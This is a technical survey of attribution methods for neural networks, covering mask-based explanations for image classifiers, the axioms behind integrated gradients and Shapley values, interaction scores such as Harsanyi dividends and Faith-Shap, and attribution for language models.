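Masks can add patterns that were not in the original image. Fong and Vedaldi found that a plain search for a mask strongly tends to produce unnatural images on which the network fails. For a photograph of a cup, the mask drew structured swirls along the rim. For a photograph of a pole against the sky, it left the pole unchanged and added sharp artefacts to the sky. Masking with constant colours or noise made these artefacts worse than masking with blur, because colours and noise allow sharper contrasts.

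As a precaution, they limit the mask to 28 × 28 values, which they enlarge and smooth to cover the image. They also add a total-variation penalty to discourage differences between neighbouring values, and shift the mask by a few pixels at random during the search so that it can't depend on exact alignment. Finding a mask takes 300 steps with these settings.

To check that the masks weren't tuned to one kind of removal, they smoothed the masks further, made them binary and applied them to 5,000 images. The class probabilities fell quickly whether the removal used blur, noise or a constant colour. The boxes that had to be blurred to suppress the class were also smaller, on average, with their masks than with several gradient and propagation methods.

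In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and some training images of the class seemed to show more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Anyone can check both findings by repeating the edits, which is an advantage over a map of abstract scores.

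The masks did poorly when the task was to point at an object. Their highest point hit the object in 37.5% of cases on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, compared with 27.9% for always choosing the centre of the image and 51.0% for the best method. Fong and Vedaldi say that the penalties suppress masks for very small objects. They also didn't expect the masks to do well, since a mask can pick out the smallest decisive part of an object, or a spoon beside it, rather than the object itself.

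### Fixing the area

The user must choose the weights of the penalties, and this choice changes the mask. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that output, area and smoothness have no common unit, so the trade-off has no clear meaning. They instead fix the area and look for the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest output. They repeat this for different areas, and the extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks whose output reaches a chosen level, usually the output for the whole image.

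To enforce the mask's area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalises any departure from a list of zeros followed by as many ones as the area requires. It weights this penalty as heavily as the computation allows, so the exact weight hardly matters. The way the mask is built keeps it smooth by limiting how fast its values can change from pixel to pixel.

In one photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. Blurring about 20% was enough to lower the score to roughly that of a completely blurred image. Fong and colleagues also found that larger masks gave higher outputs, up to the extremal area, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. They take this to mean that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. However, the search selects which pixels to add and can pick pixels that don't lower the output, which makes the result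 less striking.

They also argue that one extremal mask describes a whole family, since no smaller mask reaches the same output. This would follow if the search found the true optimum, but a gradient search on a deep network doesn't guarantee this. The claim also covers only masks that are smooth enough.

The new masks were competitive on the pointing task but not always the best. With the VGG16 network, they hit the object in 88.0% of cases on the PASCAL photographs, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM, but in 51.5% of cases on COCO, compared with 54.2% for Grad-CAM. An explanation of a network should depend on the network's weights, and the masks changed markedly when Fong and colleagues replaced the weights with random ones.

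Each mask takes 1,600 steps, so the six areas in their standard sweep take 9,600. A mask identifies a region of the input but doesn't divide the output into shares that add up. For that reason, Deng and colleagues put these masks in a separate family of methods, which select an influential subset of the features.

### Newer masks

Later work mostly changes what shapes a mask may take. A trained network can produce masks in a single pass, but *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) points out that this takes large amounts of training data, which rules it out for small data sets. *SSplain* (2025) limits the number of pixels in the mask and rewards smoothness to trace blood vessels in the retinas of premature babies. It removes pixels by multiplying them by zero, so a pixel that is already black can't affect the result.

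*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grid of mask values with one closed curve. A centre and a short Fourier series, 13 numbers in the standard setting, determine how far the curve extends in each direction. This leaves little room for adversarial patterns, but the curve can't follow a deep notch or a hole, and it fits elongated objects badly. The result is compact because of how the curve is defined, so it doesn't show that the network relies on one compact region.

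Karimzadeh and colleagues measured how much of each map lay inside outlines or boxes drawn by people. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the curve scored 0.779 and the 2019 masks 0.806 for an ordinary ResNet-50. For DINO, a network trained without labels, the curve scored 0.814 and the masks 0.758, with overlapping confidence intervals. They also claim a positive faithfulness correlation of 0.045 for DINO, but their appendix gives −0.033 for the same comparison, with an interval that includes zero. The curve took 8.6 seconds per image, compared with 6.1 for the 2019 masks and 0.1 for integrated gradients.

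Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, change the objective as well. Their method, SEAMS, penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs for the masked and original images, so a mask is penalised for strengthening the prediction as well as for weakening it. They fill the removed areas with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph, so that the network is less likely to recognise the class from leftover colour and texture.

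In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings. With an image Transformer, the probability of the class was 74.2% for SEAMS, 51.0% for integrated gradients and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. SEAMS optimises nearly what this test measures, so some advantage was to be expected. The result also depends on how finely a map ranks the pixels. Cutting the search from 500 steps to 50 reduced the time per image from 49.4 seconds to 4.9 and raised the score from 73.1% to 79.6%. They explain that longer searches leave sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels.

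Repeated searches on the same network gave similar masks. For the class probability, two masks shared about 60% of their combined area. Masks for two different networks, a Transformer and a convolutional one, shared only 13%. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on different evidence. The repeated searches make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, but an image can have more than one sufficient region. For example, if an image shows two dogs and either is enough for both networks, the search could select one dog for the first network and the other dog for the second.

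## How joint effects are divided among features

Two attribution methods can explain the same output with the same baseline and still give different scores, because features often affect the output together. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂

at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, but neither feature can raise it alone, since the product is 0 whenever either feature is 0. The whole rise is an interaction, or joint effect: a part of an output change that exists only when two or more features change together. Four common methods divide it in four ways:

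| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

For the function x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 1, because the slopes there are 2x₁x₂ = 2 and x₁² = 1. Occlusion gives each feature 1 because removing either one takes the output back to 0. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At the point (t, t) the slopes are 2t² and t², so the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 because the feature added second gets the whole increase, and each feature is second in half of the orders.

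Only integrated gradients and the Shapley value give scores that add up to 1. Unlike the Shapley value, integrated gradients gives x₁ more credit because it is squared.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a sharper example, f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). If x₁ is the number of left gloves and x₂ the number of right gloves, f counts the pairs. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so f changes only with x₁, and integrated gradients give x₁ the whole score of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because removing either kind of glove leaves no pairs. Integrated gradients suit someone who wants to know which glove is scarce, since another left glove would make a second pair and another right glove would not, while the Shapley value suits someone who wants to know which gloves were necessary for the existing pair. Sundararajan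 and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

### What the axioms leave open

If f is a sum of functions of single features, linearity, completeness and the dummy condition determine every score. They do not fully determine how to divide joint effects among features. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) describe exactly how much freedom remains, using a theorem they proved a year earlier with Tianjian Huang.

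The theorem needs one more condition, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their actual values, in any order and at any speed. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this condition along with completeness, linearity and the dummy condition are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature moves away from its final value. The weights in the average may depend on the input and the baseline, but not on the function. The result also holds for ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the kinks.

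Integrated gradients use a single monotone path, the straight line. The Shapley value averages the scores from n! monotone paths, one for each order of switching the features on. For x₁²x₂, the path that raises x₁ first gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0 and 1, and the path that raises x₂ first gives them 1 and 0. Weighted averages of these two paths give every split in between. The four conditions therefore allow x₁ any score from 0 to 1, although they exclude gradient times input and occlusion.

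Without non-decreasing positivity, even stranger methods would qualify. Suppose path A raises x₁ first, path B raises x₂ first, and a method's scores are twice those from A minus those from B. This method is complete, because 2 − 1 = 1, as well as linear, and it gives zero to features that have no effect. But for f = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), it gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2, although raising x₁ never lowers the output.

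In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy condition and implementation invariance. They took the claim from a theorem about cost sharing. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the proof doesn't transfer to deep networks because the two settings differ too much. For example, the cost of a project normally rises with each participant's demand, whereas a network's output can fall when a feature increases. The Shapley value is also an exception unless averages of path methods count as path methods, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in a remark.

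### Whether symmetry singles out the straight line

The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients are the only path method that satisfies the symmetry axiom. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) found this claim to be only partly true.

The function f = x₁x₂ shows why symmetry restricts the choice of path. On a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the score of x₁ is the area below the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas add up to 1, the area of the unit square. The features have equal roles and equal values, so symmetry requires equal areas, which the diagonal provides.

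A path that weaves across the diagonal could also split the square equally. But wherever a path leaves the diagonal, Lerma and Lucas can construct another symmetric function that varies only along that stretch, and for which the two features receive unequal scores. They conclude that if two features start at the same value and end at the same value, they must stay equal throughout a strictly monotone path.

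However, the symmetry axiom applies only to features with equal values. If two features start or end at different values, the path is free to bend. For a baseline of (0, 0) and positive inputs q₁ and q₂, the counterexample by Lerma and Lucas is the path

γᵢ(t) = tqᵢ − t(1 − t)(q₁ − q₂)².

When q₁ = q₂, the last term vanishes and the path is straight, so the method satisfies the axiom. For the input (1, 0.5), the path passes through (0.44, 0.19) halfway, whereas a straight path would pass through (0.5, 0.25). For f = x₁x₂, the scores are 0.23 and 0.27, whereas integrated gradients gives 0.25 each.

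Lerma and Lucas say that their paths are always monotone, but this is true only when the bend is small compared with the distance each feature travels. At the input (1, 3), for example, the formula first lowers x₁ to −0.56 before raising it to 1. A smaller bend fixes this without affecting the argument. Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines, but the example still refutes the claim of uniqueness.

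### Repaired characterisations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by requiring that the scores don't depend on units. If a temperature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model and baseline are adjusted to match, every score must stay the same. Any feature that differs from its baseline can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the path for any input is a stretched copy of the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). All the features on that path start at the same value and end at the same value, so by symmetry the path must be the diagonal. Stretching the diagonal keeps it straight, so the path for any input is a straight line.

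The Shapley value satisfies both symmetry and independence of units. The characterisation excludes it only by requiring a single path, and a user who has no objection to averaging over paths has no reason to accept that requirement. Three further characterisations don't assume a path at all:

| Conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy | What the Shapley value fails |
|---|---|
| Single monotone path, symmetry, independence of units | It averages over many paths |
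| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, independence of units, proportionality | Proportionality |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Linearity, division of products by exponent, continuity under Taylor approximation | Division by exponent |

If a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is all zeros, proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values. Suppose two people invest $1 and $3 in a fund that pays out whatever exceeds a total of $3, so that f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) and the payout is $1. Integrated gradients divide it into 0.25 and 0.75, in proportion to the investments. The Shapley value divides it into 0.50 and 0.50, because neither investment would pay out anything on its own. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the condition seems more natural for sharing costs than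 for explaining a network.

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as in another, the first feature gets at least as high a score per unit of change. In the investment example the two slopes are always equal, so the scores per dollar must be equal. Integrated gradients give both investors 0.25 per dollar, while the Shapley value gives 0.50 to the first and 0.17 to the second. For ReLU networks, which don't have a slope everywhere, the theorem needs either a version of symmetric monotonicity based on small finite steps or the additional condition of non-decreasing positivity.

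The last characterisation starts from products of powers of the features. For f = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value divides it equally between the two features, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider naive, since 100 of the 101 factors are x₁. Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output. It is the only method that divides every such product in proportion to the exponents and whose scores for a function are the limit of its scores for increasingly accurate Taylor approximations.

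Counting factors is less compelling when the exponent depends on how someone recorded the data. Suppose f = x₁²x₂ is the volume of a room with a square floor of side x₁ and height x₂. Integrated gradients assign 2/3 of the volume to the side. If the table lists the floor area u = x₁² instead of the side, the volume is ux₂, and area and height get 1/2 each. Independence of units doesn't prevent this change because it covers only linear conversions. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each feature in both cases.

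Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any method is best in general, pointing out that in cost sharing no single method can satisfy every desirable condition. The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues still describes integrated gradients as the only method for differentiable functions that satisfies linearity, the dummy condition, symmetry, completeness and implementation invariance, but the Shapley value with a fixed baseline also satisfies all five.

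A user can choose between the two methods by asking whether values between the baseline and the input mean anything. A dose or a price can grow gradually, so the slopes along the way are informative. A word is either in a sentence or not, so switching it on in one step is more natural.

### One formula for fourteen methods

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe many methods as different ways of dividing the same effects. They expand the network's output in a Taylor series around the baseline and sort the terms by the features they contain. The terms that contain only feature i add up to its independent effect, ψᵢ. The terms that contain exactly the features in a set S add up to the joint effect J(S). Together they give

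f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ ψᵢ + Σ_S J(S),

where the second sum covers all sets of two or more features. An attribution method then gives each feature a weighted sum of these effects, and the methods differ in their weights.

Their example is a classifier that scores a photograph as a study room by

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book,

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have a joint effect of 2. The Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3 and the desk and lamp 2/3 each. Occlusion gives the whole joint effect to every object involved, so the book gets 5 and the others get 2 each, for a total of 9.

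With a baseline of zeros, four of the rules fit in a small table. Take one term of the series, a constant times a product of powers, in which feature i has the exponent kᵢ. If feature i appears in the term, its score includes the following multiple of it:

| Method | Multiple of the term |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | kᵢ |
| Occlusion | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | kᵢ divided by the sum of all exponents |
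| Shapley value | 1 divided by the number of features in the term |

For x₁²x₂, the exponents are 2 and 1, and these rules reproduce the four pairs of scores at the start of this section.

For gradient times input, this table differs from the account by Deng and colleagues, who say that the method uses only first-order independent effects. That is correct for an expansion around the input. But around the baseline (0, 0), x₁²x₂ has no first-order terms, and gradient times input still assigns 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The method therefore counts each joint effect several times rather than ignoring it, because the slope at the input depends on the values of the other features.

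Several other methods are variations on these rules. Expected gradients applies the integrated gradients rule and averages over baselines. Prediction difference applies the occlusion rule and also averages over baselines. Occluding a whole patch assigns each pixel in it every effect that involves any of the patch's pixels, including effects that don't involve that pixel.

### Three tests of the division

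Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing effects fairly. A method should cover nearly all of the Taylor series, it should assign each effect only to the features involved, and the shares of each effect should add up to the whole. They judge that gradient times input, LRP-ε and Grad-CAM fail to cover the series. Patch occlusion, the alpha-beta rule and deep Taylor decomposition assign effects to features that aren't involved in them. Occlusion, patch occlusion and prediction difference count joint effects more than once. The six methods that satisfy all three principles are integrated gradients, expected gradients, the Shapley value, DeepSHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT.

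The proofs of fair division for methods that work backward through the layers, such as DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, apply to one layer at a time, with that layer's inputs as the features. A fair division at every layer doesn't guarantee a fair division for the whole network. DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. DeepSHAP's scores can have the correct total but be divided wrongly among the features, even in a network with one hidden layer.

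Deng and colleagues also checked their formulas numerically for seven of the methods by comparing the methods' actual scores with scores computed from the first-order and second-order terms alone. For a small sigmoid network that classified handwritten digits, the mean relative error was 0.82% for integrated gradients, 1.18% for the Shapley value and 2.46% for occlusion. But they created each baseline by adding random noise to the input, so the baseline was close to the input. Higher-order terms matter little over such a short distance, so the small errors don't show that first-order and second-order terms would be enough for a black baseline.

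Another experiment compared the principles with existing measures of quality. Methods that satisfied all three usually had lower infidelity, which is the average squared error when using the scores to predict how removing parts of the image changes the output. They were also slightly better on average at locating objects in photographs. Deng and colleagues don't claim that satisfying the principles makes a method ideal. In their 2025 survey, they go further and say that principles of this kind can rule out a method but can't verify one.

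They suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better, because integrated gradients tend to favour bright pixels. Their formula doesn't support this as a general rule, since it splits a term between features according to their exponents, not their values. For x₁x₂ at (1, 3), integrated gradients give each feature half. Integrated gradients give more credit to the feature with the larger value in the investment example, and to the one with the smaller value in the glove example.

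### Why methods agree

The rules also determine when methods give the same scores. If a function has no joint effects, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give each feature its independent effect. If every feature in its joint effects has an exponent of 1, integrated gradients and the Shapley value still agree, because equal exponents give equal shares. This covers the study room example and every quadratic function. The two methods first differ on third-order terms such as x₁²x₂.

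Gradient times input and occlusion give the same attributions for the study room, including 5 for the book, because every exponent is 1 and both methods therefore count each term in full. All four methods also nearly agree when the baseline is very close to the input, because only the first-order terms matter there.

So agreement between two methods is evidence about the function rather than about the quality of the map. It also suggests an inexpensive check for joint effects. Occlusion counts the joint effect of a set S once for each of its |S| features, so the sum of the occlusion scores exceeds the change in output by

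Σ_S (|S| − 1) J(S).

For x₁²x₂, the excess is 2 − 1 = 1, which is the joint effect. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), where occlusion gives both features 0, the excess is 0 − 1 = −1. The check needs one evaluation per feature, plus one each for the input and the baseline. A large excess, positive or negative, means the choice of method matters for that prediction. A small excess is less conclusive, because positive and negative joint effects can cancel.

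A ReLU network has no Taylor series at a kink, and min(x₁, x₂) has a kink at the baseline (0, 0). The exponent rule therefore can't explain why integrated gradients give x₁ the whole score in the glove example. Deng and colleagues suggest replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the integrated gradients of such an approximation approach those of the ReLU network as the approximation gets sharper, provided that the straight line doesn't run along a kink. Even for a smooth network, the series may not converge. The Taylor series of a sigmoid around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π, and a unit in a trained network can easily receive inputs outside that range.

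### Scoring joint effects directly

Instead of dividing a joint effect among the features, a user can report it as a separate number. For two features, this takes four outputs:

J({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

where v(S) is the value of the coalition S with a fixed baseline. For a larger set, the formula adds and subtracts the values of all its subsets:

J(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

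where T runs over the subsets of S. Game theorists call this number the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who introduced it in 1963. Deng and colleagues prove that it equals the joint effect in the Taylor series. Unlike the series, it needs no derivatives, so it also works for ReLU networks and decision trees.

For the glove function at (1, 3), the four outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the joint effect is 1. A negative joint effect means the features partly replace each other. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), x₁ alone gives 1, x₂ alone gives 3, and both give 3, so the joint effect is 3 − 1 − 3 + 0 = −1.

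Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee proposed in 2021, use second derivatives instead. The integrated gradient of feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again. For two different features i and j, this gives

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

The results form a table with a row and a column for each feature. The entries in row i add up to the integrated gradient of feature i, and the whole table adds up to the change in output. Each diagonal entry is meant to be one feature's own effect, and each pair of different features appears twice off the diagonal.

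For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the second derivative is 1 everywhere and the integral of αβ is 1/4. The two entries for the pair therefore add up to 1/2, and the diagonal entries are 1/4 each. Half of a pure product appears as the features' own effects, although neither feature does anything alone. The two approaches compare as follows, with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Function and input | Own effects, dividends | Joint effect, dividends | Own effects, integrated Hessians | Joint effect, integrated Hessians |
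|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 4/9 and 1/9 | 4/9 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 3 | −1 | 0 and 3 | 0 |

Integrated Hessians give no interaction for the last two functions because both are linear along the straight line, so their second derivatives there are zero. The second derivatives of any ReLU network are also zero between its kinks. The usual remedy is to replace the ReLUs with softplus before computing the second derivatives. This produces non-zero interactions, but their size depends on how much the user smooths the network.

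A joint effect also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0), x₁x₂ at (1, 1) has a joint effect of only 0.25, and each feature has an independent effect of 0.25. The joint effect also depends on which output is explained. Suppose a logit is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the features don't interact. The corresponding probability is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, which gives a joint effect of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The sigmoid creates this interaction, so a user who wants to know which features the network combines should explain the logit.

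### Limiting the size of the groups

There are 2ⁿ dividends for n features, so nobody could read them all even if they were easy to compute. One can ignore groups larger than pairs, but the scores then no longer add up to the change in output. For a photograph, the dividend of a pair is also nearly useless, because it is computed from an image in which all but two pixels are black.

The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced in 2020, scores groups of up to k features, where the user chooses k. Each of these groups gets its own dividend. The dividend of any larger group is divided equally among the groups of size k that it contains. With k = 1, the index is the Shapley value. With k = 2, a pair's score is a weighted average of the four-output calculation over all coalitions of the other features, so it also uses images in which many other pixels are present.

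For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros and k = 2, the only non-zero dividend is 1, for all three features together. The three pairs share it equally, so each pair gets 1/3 and the single features get 0.

Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) chooses the scores that best predict the network's output across all coalitions. It extends KernelSHAP's regression, with the same weights, by adding a coefficient for every group of up to k features. For x₁x₂x₃ and k = 2, let a be the coefficient of each feature and b that of each pair. The coefficients must sum to 1, the value of the full coalition, so 3a + 3b = 1. The regression predicts a for a coalition of one feature and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for a coalition of two. The true value is 0 in both cases, so the regression minimises 3a² + 3(a + 1/3)², which gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

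| | Score of each feature | Score of each pair | Prediction with one feature | Prediction with two features | Prediction with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Actual output | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 1/3 for the Shapley–Taylor index and 1/6 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap fits better, but it gives every feature a negative individual score even though no feature ever lowers the output. It is preferable for predicting the effect of removing features, but its scores for single features are easy to misread.

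### From twenty features to a thousand

Even if the groups are limited to pairs, their number grows quickly. A digit image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, has about 11 billion. Integrated Hessians need one extra backward pass per feature at each sample point, because each pass gives one row of the table. For the indices based on coalitions, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features, as it does for Shapley values. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework that computes several of these indices doesn't scale past about 20 features.

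*SPEX* (2025) reaches about 1,000 features, for which there are 499,500 pairs and roughly 10³⁰¹ coalitions. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for those. To do so, it writes the output as a Fourier series over coalitions,

v(T) = Σ_S F(S) · (−1)^(number of features in both S and T).

Each term changes sign whenever a feature in S switches on or off. For a product of two features that are both 1, with a baseline of zeros, the coefficients are 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each single feature and 1/4 for the pair. Other scores can be computed from these coefficients. For example, the Shapley value of feature i is −2 times the sum of F(S)/|S| over the sets S that contain i and have an odd number of members. For the product above, this gives each feature the correct value, −2 × (−1/4) = 1/2.

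Small errors in the outputs affect Fourier coefficients less than they affect dividends. Each Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs with plus and minus signs, so if no output is off by more than 0.01, no coefficient is either. The dividend of ten features is a sum of 1,024 outputs with plus and minus signs, so its error can reach 10.24. *SPEX* gives this amplification of noise as a reason to avoid dividends in practice.

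But a function with few dividends can have many Fourier coefficients. A product of ten features has one non-zero dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of size 1/1,024, which are hard to tell from noise. The method therefore suits networks in which most interactions involve only a few features. It also has no proof of accuracy yet, and *SPEX* leaves the theoretical analysis to future work. The method modifies a 2014 search algorithm that, in its original form, failed on every problem in the paper.

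*ProxySPEX* is designed to run the network fewer times. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the network's outputs on a sample of coalitions, then finds the interactions in the trees, which take far less computation to evaluate than the network. Because these interactions belong to the trees, they describe the network only as well as the trees predict its output on coalitions that weren't used to fit them.

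## Explaining language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To explain its output, the user has to decide what counts as a feature, what replaces an absent feature, and which number to explain. Features can be tokens, phrases or whole passages of the prompt. They can also be hidden units, in which case the attribution shows which parts of the network, rather than which words, produced the output.

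### Tokens, phrases and passages

Tokens are the obvious features because the network receives them one by one. But a long word may consist of several tokens, and a thousand scores are hard to read at once. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use sentences instead. When a method scores single tokens, they average the scores within each sentence. Unlike summing, averaging doesn't preserve completeness, and it lowers the score of a long sentence that contains a single decisive word.

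Text has no equivalent of a black pixel. A zero vector is easy to insert, but it isn't the vector of any word. A mask token suits models such as BERT, which were trained with it, but most text generators were not. Deleting a word leaves only real words, but it shifts the position of every later word and may break the grammar. Walker and Ewetz replace whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. One of the methods they test fills the gap with another language model's prediction. This keeps the text natural, but a good prediction can restore the information that the test was supposed to remove.

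Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, used zero vectors to compare token attributions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked tokens remained, and again when only those tokens were missing. The table gives the first result minus the second, over a range of cut-offs, so higher is better:

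| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The gradient did worse than a random order on two of the three data sets. Integrated gradients did better than gradient times input on all three, but averaging the attention weights did better still. Layer-wise target propagation, the researchers' own method, passes the target token's output vector back through the layers in a single pass. Its rule for the softmax does not preserve completeness. Every score in the table depends on how the model responds to zero vectors, so a different replacement might change the ranking.

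### Answers with many tokens

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the earlier tokens. An answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.45. Multiplying the probabilities creates joint effects that the network itself may not contain. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, −0.11 − 0.69 = −0.80, so a linear method can explain each token separately and add the scores.

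Many tokens in a long answer would appear in any fluent reply, and they can dominate the sum. The user can avoid this by explaining a contrast. If the model has to choose between "Mary" and "John", the difference between their logits cancels whatever raises both equally. A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much changing part of the prompt shifts the model's whole next-token distribution. It doesn't require a target token, but it can't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely.

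### Shapley values for financial phrases

If the features are a few phrases, exact Shapley values take only a handful of evaluations. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, compute them for financial text, with a fixed baseline that they write by hand. One example describes a company as a leading "AI lending marketplace". The features are "AI" and "lending", and the baseline deletes both. BART-Large-MNLI, a general text classifier, gives these probabilities for the company's sector:

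| Words present | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AI | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| lending | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

"AI" raises the technology probability by 0.58 on its own and by 0.51 when "lending" is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The value for "lending" is −0.22. For finance, the values are −0.31 for "AI" and 0.48 for "lending". The −0.31 average does not show the strong joint effect of the two words. "AI" lowers the finance probability by 0.13 alone but by 0.49 when "lending" is present.

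In other examples, the baseline is a neutral sentence. FinBERT, a model of financial sentiment, scores "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. Relative to a bland sentence about a financial statement, "strong" gets 0.95 and "earnings" gets 0.05. When "stable" replaces "strong", the total barely changes, but "stable" gets 0.57 and "earnings" 0.34. Chen and Guo explain that "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable.

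They prove that these scores meet several expectations from finance. For example, if a word never lowers the output, its score can't be negative, and a consistently more positive word can't get a lower score. They prefer Shapley values to integrated gradients partly because word vectors may not preserve the order from "weak" to "strong".

These guarantees let us infer properties of the scores from the model's behaviour, but not the reverse. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" gets a score of 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, which Chen and Guo relate to what investors look for in a growing company. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that had simply seen "gross margin" more often in good news. A disagreement with domain knowledge can be more useful. The sector classifier gave a hedge fund that trades with machine learning a 64% probability of being in technology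 and only a 14% probability of being in finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" contributed 0.50 to the technology probability, while the phrases about investment and trading contributed little to either sector. Chen and Guo suggest fine-tuning the model on financial text.

### Tracing an answer through earlier generated text

A language model that answers in several steps uses its own earlier sentences as well as the prompt. Suppose the prompt includes the facts that Ann has 3 apples (P1), she buys 4 more (P2), and each is worth $2 (P3). The model generates "She has 7 apples" (G1) and then "They are worth $14" (G2). If the user attributes G2 directly to the prompt, P3 may get nearly all the credit, because the model can take the number 7 from G1.

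Walker and Ewetz call the direct approach row attribution. Their alternative, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), chains the scores through the generated sentences:

1. Attribute each generated sentence to everything before it, using any existing method.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that each sentence's incoming scores add up to 1.
3. Multiply the scores along every route from the prompt to the answer, and add up the routes.

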